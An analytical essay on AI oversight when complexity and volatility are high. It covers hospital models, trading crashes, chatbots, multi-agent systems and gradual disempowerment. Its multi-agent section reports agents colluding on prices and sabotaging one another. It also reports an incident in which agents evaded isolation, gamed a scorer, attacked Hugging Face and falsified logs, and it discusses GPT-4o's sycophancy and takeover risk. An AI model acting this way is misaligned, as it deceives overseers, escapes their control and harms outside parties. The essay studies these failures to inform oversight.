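The most plausible reading is that GPT-6 Astra was much better at this work than GPT-5.6 Sol and the pass-or-fail score exaggerated the difference. Thesis9 reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its networks before. The pass rate can't show whether that behaviour was new or had been growing in earlier models.

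### How slow pressure produces a sudden shift

So far the slow changes have been inside a model or a score. The people and institutions around an AI system can also change suddenly under slow pressure, and a small equation shows how:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Let x describe how nurses on a ward use the hospital's prediction model, and let r be the pressure to save time. When x is negative, the nurses check the model's scores themselves, and when it is positive, they accept them unchecked. The term x represents imitation, because nurses tend to do what their colleagues do, and −x³ stops the habit from growing without limit. The equation is a standard illustration with arbitrary units.

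When r = 0, there are two stable states, x = −1 and x = 1. Suppose the ward starts at −1, where everyone checks. A small disturbance, such as one careless week, shrinks at the rate 3x² − 1, which is 2 at x = −1. As r rises, the checking state moves up slowly and the ward recovers from disturbances more slowly. A tipping point lies between the two stable states, and if a disturbance pushes x past it, the ward doesn't return to the checking state.

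| Pressure (r) | Checking state (x) | Recovery rate | Time to halve a disturbance | Push needed to tip the ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.11 |

At r ≈ 0.385 the recovery rate reaches zero and the checking state disappears. The ward then moves to x ≈ 1.15, where nurses accept the scores without checking them. A manager who looked only at the nurses' average behaviour would have seen it drift slowly from −1 to −0.63, then suddenly change by almost five times that amount. The manager would blame the last small increase in pressure, although nearly all the pressure had built up before it.

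Undoing that last increase doesn't restore the old habit. If r returns to 0.30, the ward stays near x = 1.13, and the unchecked state disappears only when r falls below −0.385. Rollback therefore works badly after such a shift. Managers would have to remove far more pressure than the last increase added, or retrain the staff directly.

But the shift takes time. If r rises from 0.38 to 0.395, the ward needs about 18 time units to reach x = 1, and x stays below −0.34 for roughly the first 14. If managers lower r to 0.30 during those 14 units, the nurses return to checking. Fast monitoring could therefore still help after the ward passes the critical pressure, provided someone recognises the slow initial change as the start of a larger one.

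### Early-warning signals

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) explains how the slower recovery before a shift might serve as a warning. When a system recovers more slowly, the effects of each disturbance last longer and add to those of the next, so readings vary more and consecutive readings are more strongly correlated. In the ward model, with small random disturbances of constant size, raising r from 0 to 0.38 increases the variance about tenfold and the correlation between readings one time unit apart from 0.14 to 0.83.

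An overseer could watch for both signs without knowing the equation, and they have appeared before shifts in laboratory populations and in at least one experiment on a whole lake. But the method can miss a shift, because a large enough shock can tip a system without warning even when it still recovers quickly from smaller ones. Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen found neither sign before the abrupt warmings recorded in Greenland ice from the last ice age, and concluded that random disturbances had probably caused the warmings. A sudden staff shortage could also tip the hospital without warning.

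False alarms are also common. Variance rises with noise, even if recovery hasn't slowed. Correlation is less sensitive to noise, but it rises if disturbances start to last longer. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings noted that researchers gathering evidence for these signals often looked only at records they already knew ended in a sudden shift. In simulations, choosing records this way produced apparent warnings even when the shift had happened by chance. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023) found the methods unreliable in records from real lakes.

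No one seems to have published a test of slow-recovery signals in the training of a large language model. Kolt and colleagues compare new AI abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing, but only as an analogy, and they don't test for warning signs. The closest work is on small networks. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo et al., 2023) reports that certain oscillations in the loss early in training indicate whether a network will later grok. This is a useful warning sign, but a different one from slow recovery.

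Grokking would be a good place to start a proper test, because researchers can train thousands of small networks with little compute. They would need to include networks that never grok, so that they could count false alarms as well as misses. They would also need to keep the training settings constant, since changing the learning rate alters how much the loss varies even when no new ability is forming.

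Such tests also need many readings. An overseer needs about 200 in each of two periods to distinguish a correlation of 0.14 from one of 0.42 (its value in the ward model at r = 0.30) by three standard errors. One training run can supply all 400 readings, but a developer that tests one new model a month would need more than 33 years to collect them.

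## How does the mix of complexity and volatility differ between deployments?

The number of readings an overseer gets, and the time available to act on them, depend on where an AI system is deployed. An overseer who gets one reading a month has to work differently from one who gets a thousand a second. Deployments also differ in how many factors interact, how fast conditions change, how soon harm becomes visible, and whether anyone can undo it. The table gives rough comparisons on these four points for five kinds of deployment.

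| Deployment | Interacting factors | Speed of change | When harm shows | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital prediction | Many | Months, with occasional shocks | Hours for the patient, days to weeks in the records | The software change, but not a missed illness |
| Financial trading | Few for one agent, many for the market | Seconds | Seconds to minutes | Some trades |
| Companion and advice chatbots | Many, and different for each user | Slow in users, fast in the models | Weeks to years | Rarely in full |
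| Software agents sharing systems | Many | Minutes to hours | Minutes to months | Damaged files often, leaked data never |
| The wider economy | More than anyone can list | Years | Years | Unclear |

### Hospital prediction

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so hospitals want early warning. In 2018 the US software company Epic Systems released a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

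In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. When one patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63 per cent of the time, below the 76 to 83 per cent that Epic had reported.

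University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic's developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team used a stricter definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

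This failure was a problem of complexity, because the score's meaning depended on how each hospital tests, treats and bills. It could have happened even if nothing had changed over time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's ranking score in outside tests ranged from 47 per cent, slightly worse than chance, to 83 per cent.

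Each hospital can adjust Epic's second sepsis model using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the model through 227,091 visits at four US health systems. The model ranked patients correctly 82 to 92 per cent of the time and outperformed the old one at all four. But to catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37, so Michigan would have missed more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

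Even at the right thresholds, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged visits were false alarms. Laboratory speed also mattered, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a standard blood count. At Michigan, 30 per cent of sepsis cases met the criteria before a usable score was available.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that ranks more than 5 million US veterans by their risk of dying or going into hospital within 90 days. The study found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018, but the share of false alarms among the highest-risk tenth of veterans then rose from 81.6 per cent in 2018 to 84.3 in 2019 and 85.7 in 2020.

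Kolla and colleagues link the decline mainly to the pandemic, but the larger of the two drops came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores. They measured outcomes for the December 2019 scores in March 2020, when the pandemic was only just reaching US hospitals, so something else probably contributed. Rebuilding the model without the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift. The model's overall accuracy barely changed, because most patients are at low risk and easy to classify.

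*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) found a more gradual decline in four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. In a model that predicts patient deterioration, the ranking score fell only from 82 to 81 per cent in the first six months, but calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, was already getting worse. The usual measure of calibration, a slope that should equal 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates differences in risk between patients, which matters if a hospital acts whenever predicted risk passes a fixed level.

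Staff had to wait one to three days to learn whether that model had been right, and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic model. Missing and late inputs were visible immediately, and they were more closely associated with the loss of calibration than were changes in the patient population. With only four systems, the association doesn't prove that late data caused the decline, but overseers can watch for missing and late inputs while they wait for outcomes.

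Clalit Health Services in Israel used this kind of monitoring on a model with 48 inputs. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that the monitor detected a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023, and that staff traced it to a test kit introduced that March. The model predicts hospital admissions a year ahead, so waiting for outcomes could have delayed the discovery until 2024.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital departments set thresholds in advance for suspending a model and keep a rollback plan for every update. But a rollback can't correct for a new test kit or undo a delay in a patient's treatment.

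### Financial trading

On May 6, 2010, the people overseeing US financial markets had minutes to respond to what became known as the flash crash. The two main market regulators published their official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

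High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

Then an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the contract's price began to recover. No similar rule covered individual shares, and some traded for a penny before recovering.

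A program that looks only at recent volume is about as simple as the trading agent in the earlier example. The crash came from how these programs reacted to one another, so the market was complex even though each program was simple. The market was also tightly coupled, because a fall in one contract spread to hundreds of shares within minutes. The five-second pause worked without anyone knowing the cause of the crash, which remained in dispute for years. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulation that they said had contributed to it.

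Exchanges reversed some of the trading by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 per cent away from those of a few moments earlier. They did not cancel sales made at a 50 per cent discount.

US regulators later added price limits for individual shares and lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. Market-wide trading then halted four times in March 2020. But halts can interact too. On August 24, 2015, almost 1,300 halts in single securities made it hard to value the funds that held those securities. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016, and suspended it the same week, after investors seemed to rush to sell before trading stopped.

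The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" if they all respond to the same signal by selling at once.

A little arithmetic shows why similarity matters so much. Suppose each of n agents buys or sells a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The standard deviation of their combined trading is

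√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 100 independent agents, this is 10. If ρ is only 0.1, it rises to 33, and if all the agents act identically, it is 100. A correlation that would be hard to notice between two agents therefore more than triples the swing in the market, and tests of one agent at a time can't reveal that correlation.

Computer Weekly reports that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of agents lead to herding. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, included market correlations in its 2025 list of indicators for supervisors to follow, according to A-Team Insight. Both measures are sensible, but agents that trade differently on ordinary days could still respond alike to a shock that is new to all of them.

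Human approval can cover only a small part of this activity. Breeden said that a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Rappler reports that the FSB's draft guidance proposed human approval only for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size. A size limit would not have caught the high-frequency traders of 2010, who made many small trades. The FSB has since finalised 12 sound practices for financial firms.

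Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models. But the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record concerns from the Bank's expert advisers that agents may act too quickly for kill switches and circuit breakers to stop them, and that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions. A five-second pause avoids most of this disruption because it ends before anyone needs the service back.

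### Companion and advice chatbots

A trading loss shows up in seconds. If a chatbot gradually makes someone more isolated, the user and the developer may not notice for months, and the user may enjoy every conversation.

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial, and spent less time with other people.

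The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to the chatbot more. Everyone in the trial also used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether having one is better than having none. The comparisons between assigned groups are more reliable. They suggest that voice was better than text for people who used the chatbot a little, but that this advantage faded with heavy use. A developer that asked only whether voice is good or bad for users would get a misleading answer.

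Four weeks may also be too short. Suppose voice makes people lonelier than text by 0.05 standard deviations a month. With about 327 people in each group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of √(2/327), or 0.08 standard deviations, so the trial would probably miss the effect. If the effect kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 0.6 standard deviations after a year, which is large. For the first month's effect to equal three standard errors, the trial would need about 7,200 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if the researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start.

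A longer trial needs fewer people, but developers replace their models every few months. By the time researchers had a year of results, most users would have moved to a different model. Chatbots are hard to study because they combine complexity and volatility. The harm is slow and depends on many factors, while the product that may cause it changes quickly.

Later research has found ways to learn more in a month. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, reports trials with 3,532 people. The researchers adjusted a direction in a model's activations to make the model seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. A moderate setting made the model most appealing and produced the most attachment, but extensive use over a month brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological and social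 health. Because the researchers controlled one trait of the model, the result may also help predict the effects of later models with the same trait. This use of interpretability methods doesn't require understanding the whole model.

By contrast, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. Both results could be true if the relief is short-lived. A developer that monitors how people feel at the end of each conversation would then see steady success.

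Averages can also hide serious harm to a small share of users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

A developer can restore an old model in hours, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update, but the rollback won't repair friendships a user has lost. Withdrawing a model can also cause harm. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role play in 2023, many users reacted as if they had lost a partner. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored the old model for paying customers within days after protests. For users who are already attached to a model, a gradual change with warning may be safer than a fast rollback.

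### Software agents that share systems

Chatbots mostly affect their users one at a time. Agents that share a computer system also affect one another, and can do so very quickly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes what happened when groups of Claude models shared markets, codebases and computing resources.

In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. They had no other way to coordinate, so they began asking for a turn about 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. It makes sense for one agent to ask often, but when every agent does it, the system is too busy handling requests to run the jobs. A simple limit on requests would probably have prevented this, even if nobody had understood the agents' reasons.

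Overseeing a second experiment required more understanding. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, bought it at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. An overseer who monitored their messages would then have found nothing. But in the textbook version of this game, competition pushes the price down to about the wholesale cost. An overseer who knew that could compare the agents' prices with the wholesale cost and see that something was wrong. The textbook theory serves as a small world model that the overseer can use to decide what to monitor.

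Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another. In 98 per cent of runs with Claude Mythos 5, they eventually agreed a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. Each agent was following a legitimate instruction. Examining one agent's activations might explain why it became hostile, but the conflict arose from the instructions given to the other two.

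The agents in these groups behaved alike partly because they were all copies of one model. In another test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different makers and information, so the experiments may overstate how often agents fail together.

The largest known incident of this kind took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to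 complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. A person reading one message a minute would have needed almost 20 hours to read them all. On July 11, once an agent had confirmed a way in, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

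Restoring an earlier state is little use when that state produced the problem. OpenAI had already tried something like a rollback. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage in a software store that they shared. On July 6 the company switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the evening of July 8 the agents had created the board they used for the attack. The reset had removed the messages but not the impossible tasks, the shared store or the agents' readiness to help one another.

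Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests, so the incident provides little evidence of how well they would have worked. Anderson also argues that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member is safe alone. Since copies of a model can go wrong together, he recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family.

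Explaining the incident took far longer than the incident itself. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of computing to have AI agents read some 1,300 transcripts. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. A long record helps with complexity only if the systems under investigation can't alter it, and here they had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently as small tests.

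OpenAI also could not end every part of the attack alone. Most of the agents stopped on July 12, probably because an outside process shut them down. On July 13 Hugging Face locked out the rest. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to close another route the agents had been using. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations govern under shared rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. OpenAI's agents started in the first setting and reached the third. Hugging Face could cancel stolen login details, but nobody could guarantee the return of every copy of its private data.

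### The wider economy

When a deployment affects a whole society, nobody is outside that society to roll back the changes. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) distinguishes sudden failures, such as a blackout caused by AI systems running an electricity grid, from slow erosion, such as the increasing polarisation it attributes partly to social media algorithms.

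Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction for the most extreme risks in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI system. An accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption. Each is survivable, but together they weaken society until it collapses from a shock it could once have absorbed. The hospital ward under slow pressure weakened in a similar way, as smaller and smaller disturbances could tip it.

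*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, suggests how this could happen even if no AI system ever seizes power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do most of that work more cheaply, that need weakens, and so does people's influence. States funded by oil revenue are a partial parallel, because governments that don't depend on their citizens' taxes often give less weight to what citizens want.

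The argument then depends on how changes in the economy, the state and the culture interact. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws. Governments that no longer need taxes from wages have less reason to resist those companies. As AI systems produce more of what people read and watch, the culture may also make these changes seem normal. Each change removes a check on the others, so studying them separately would understate the risk.

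Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the OpenAI incident, doubted this in a 2025 response to the paper. He argued that the scenario is not very plausible if developers can easily make AI systems do what their users want, because people could ask such systems to protect their interests and warn them when they were losing influence. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) objects that answers to the problem often move it somewhere else. For example, if the answer is that the state will share out the wealth, something still has to keep the state responsive to people it no longer needs.

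A good adviser helps people who can still act on advice but is much less useful once they have lost that power, so a lot depends on whether they use their influence early enough. Earlier waves of automation destroyed many jobs and still left workers with plenty of influence, which is some comfort, but those machines replaced only some kinds of work. The paper gives a plausible mechanism but no good estimate of how fast it would operate or how likely it is.

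Measurement would be slow because national income statistics usually appear at most four times a year. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which took a well-adjusted monitor about 600 readings to detect, would take about 150 years to detect with quarterly figures. Overseers could detect it somewhat sooner by comparing regions or industries that adopt AI at different speeds.

Suppose a tax authority replaces its human assessors with an AI system and stops training new ones. A rollback would then mean bringing back the assessors rather than restoring last year's software. If 8 per cent of those still able to return retire or lose their skills each year, only 43 per cent of the original group would be left after ten years. The authority would also need the money to employ them and a law that let them overrule the system. Going back alone would be expensive because other countries that kept their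 AI systems would have lower costs.

The change might also weaken the institutions that would have to decide to reverse it. If voters have lost influence over the government, they can't easily order it to give that influence back. In the other deployments, the harm seldom damages people's ability to shut the system off.

So the useful work has to happen in advance. A government could put an expiry date on each power it delegates to AI, so that the delegation ends unless the government decides to renew it. It could also keep training some assessors and have them run the office without AI for a week each year. These measures cost money every year and may never be needed, like the spare stock a firm holds in case of a disruption. They are proposals by analogy, and nobody has tested them against gradual disempowerment.

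The best tool and its main weakness differ for each deployment.

| Deployment | Leading tool | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital prediction | Tests at each site, followed by continuous checks on the inputs | Inputs can look normal after their link with illness has changed |
| Financial trading | Automatic halts | Halts can disturb linked markets, and agents may act alike only in a crisis |
| Companion and advice chatbots | Large randomised trials with long follow-up | Developers replace the model before the results arrive |
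| Software agents sharing systems | Monitoring of the whole group, with limits on requests and access | No single organisation can stop agents that cross into other organisations' systems |
| The wider economy | Comparisons between early and late adopters, and expiry dates on delegated powers | Measurement is slow, and reversal depends on institutions that may have weakened |

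## What can oversight do when complexity and volatility are both high?

In financial markets and in software that many agents share, a large number of factors interact and conditions can change within minutes. Complexity and volatility make each other worse there, because an overseer's error grows with their product. Overseers have no time to find out what is wrong, but if they respond quickly without understanding the system, they can add to the damage. Charles Perrow described a similar problem in his work on industrial accidents.

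### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where more than half of a reactor's core melted. He explains in *Accidents, Normal* that four failures combined. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone, but together the failures produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators made the accident worse by following their training.

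Perrow called accidents like this "normal". They are rare, but he considered them inevitable in any system with both complex interactions and tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs. Tight coupling means that processes can't wait, steps have to happen in a fixed order, and there is little slack in time, equipment or staff.

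The two properties require different kinds of control. When small failures combine unexpectedly, only the people closest to them are likely to understand what is happening, so they need freedom to act on their own judgement. When a failure spreads quickly, the response has to be immediate and coordinated, which requires central control because only the people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Perrow doubted that an organisation could be centralised and decentralised at once. He saw no clear solution except a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he thought its owners should redesign it, scale it back sharply or abandon it.

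The same conflict could arise with several hundred coding agents that edit live software. An engineer who knows the payment code may recognise that a strange error comes from last night's change to the tax tables. Operators in a central control room can't see that cause, but they can see the error spreading to six other services and can stop them all. Making the engineer wait for permission lets the error spread further, but if every engineer acts alone, one repair may undo another.

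Tight coupling and volatility are different properties. A dam is tightly coupled but not volatile, because it may hardly change for fifty years, but if its wall fails, the valley below can flood within minutes. A chain of fashion shops is volatile but loosely coupled, because its stock changes every few weeks but a bad order at one branch does little harm to the rest. Perrow's theory therefore doesn't directly cover an AI system that its developer keeps replacing. But tight coupling makes volatility more dangerous, because each change affects more of the system before anyone can respond.

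### Is the theory too pessimistic?

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous but reject his conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding backups and extra safety devices). Redundancy does add complexity and can cause accidents. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can also prepare for an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats.

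Their alternative is STAMP, Leveson's method of treating safety as a problem of control. Engineers first define constraints that the system must never violate, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. They then decide who enforces each constraint at every level, from operator to regulator. Finally, they check that each controller, whether a person or a program, has an accurate model of what it controls and receives feedback about it.

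Missing feedback contributed to a water contamination accident in Walkerton, Canada, in which 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private companies that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the responsible ministries.

This is a good answer to the claim that only abandoning or rebuilding such systems will help. The dilemma remains, however, because overseers lack accurate models when complexity and volatility are both high. Dulac and colleagues also accept that separating the parts of a system makes it somewhat less efficient, and that engineers alone can't decide how much risk is acceptable.

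*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applied Perrow's theory to AI. Older translation programs worked in stages, so developers could check for errors between them. A single neural network that does the whole job has no such checkpoints, which makes it complex in Perrow's sense. Bianchi and colleagues thought AI was not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, but they expected this to change. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board, suggests it has.

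The essay adds two properties to Perrow's pair. Incompleteness means that AI models work only up to a certain level of accuracy, so some failures are part of normal operation. Availability means that almost anyone can run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor. Suppose each deployment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. With 1,000 independent deployments, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The essay argues largely by analogy and gives no accident rates, so it gives better support for the view that such accidents are possible than for the claim that one is "only a matter of time".

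### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then rolled back a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of users, and newer data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately and then combines them. It initially concluded that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model during training for the kind of answer that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

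Testing changes separately can miss a problem that they cause together. Suppose the main signal resists flattery with a strength of 5, and each of three changes pushes the model towards flattery with a strength of 2. Any two changes have a combined strength of 4, so the main signal still prevails. All three have a combined strength of 6, and the model starts to flatter. Tests of each change alone, or even of every pair, would not reveal the problem.

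OpenAI's standard tests of the combined model also looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI spent two days watching how people used the model and what they reported, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid creating new faults. Several days later, OpenAI was still working out the cause.

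### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, investigated, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the sequence of events.

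Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It ran on eight servers, which still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. For a new trading programme due to start on August 1, 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

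When the market opened, the seven updated servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff could see an unusually large position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The technology team searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. If the eight servers shared the orders equally, this could have made the faulty trading up to eight times as fast.

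| | GPT-4o | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| What combined | Several training changes | New code on seven servers, old code on the eighth and a reused flag |
| Early sign | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | 97 automatic emails named Power Peg before the market opened |
| First response | New standing instructions | A search for the fault while trading continued |
| Earlier state | A version that had already served the public | Code that was unsafe with the new orders |
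| Time from start to end | About five days | About 45 minutes |

The two cases suggest that a company can sometimes roll back a system without knowing what caused the problem, as long as it has a known good state to return to. OpenAI did not fully understand why its model had become sycophantic, but it had an earlier version that behaved better. Knight's staff restored old code that had been harmless in July, when no orders used the flag to request the new service. On August 1, orders did use the flag that way, and the old code was no longer harmless. A known good state therefore includes the inputs and connected systems as well as the software. A company can test a rollback in advance by running the old version on a copy of the system with current inputs.

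The earlier state may also be better than the current one but still flawed. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so rolling back the update reduced the problem but did not necessarily remove it.

Both cases also fit an objection to Perrow's account of unforeseeable accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that people often knew about the risks before a disaster, but organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. OpenAI's testers had raised doubts. Knight's system sent 97 emails about "Power Peg disabled" in the hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages.

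But warnings are easier to recognise after a failure. Perrow points out that nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions as the one that failed but no accident. To judge how clear Knight's warning was, one would need to know how many similar emails its staff received on ordinary days.

### Stop first and diagnose later

Knight could have stopped the faulty trading by disconnecting the router, even if nobody there had heard of Power Peg. The SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Suppose an hour's disconnection would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business. Preventing one minute of the faulty trading would then have saved about $10 million, enough to cover ten unnecessary disconnections of that length.

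An automatic stop could have acted sooner. Many of the unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block new orders. If the unwanted positions, which reached about $6.65 billion, had all built up in that account at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so a limit this low might have caused false alarms. A more specific control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. This is the kind of constraint recommended in STAMP, because it works whatever the cause of the excess orders.

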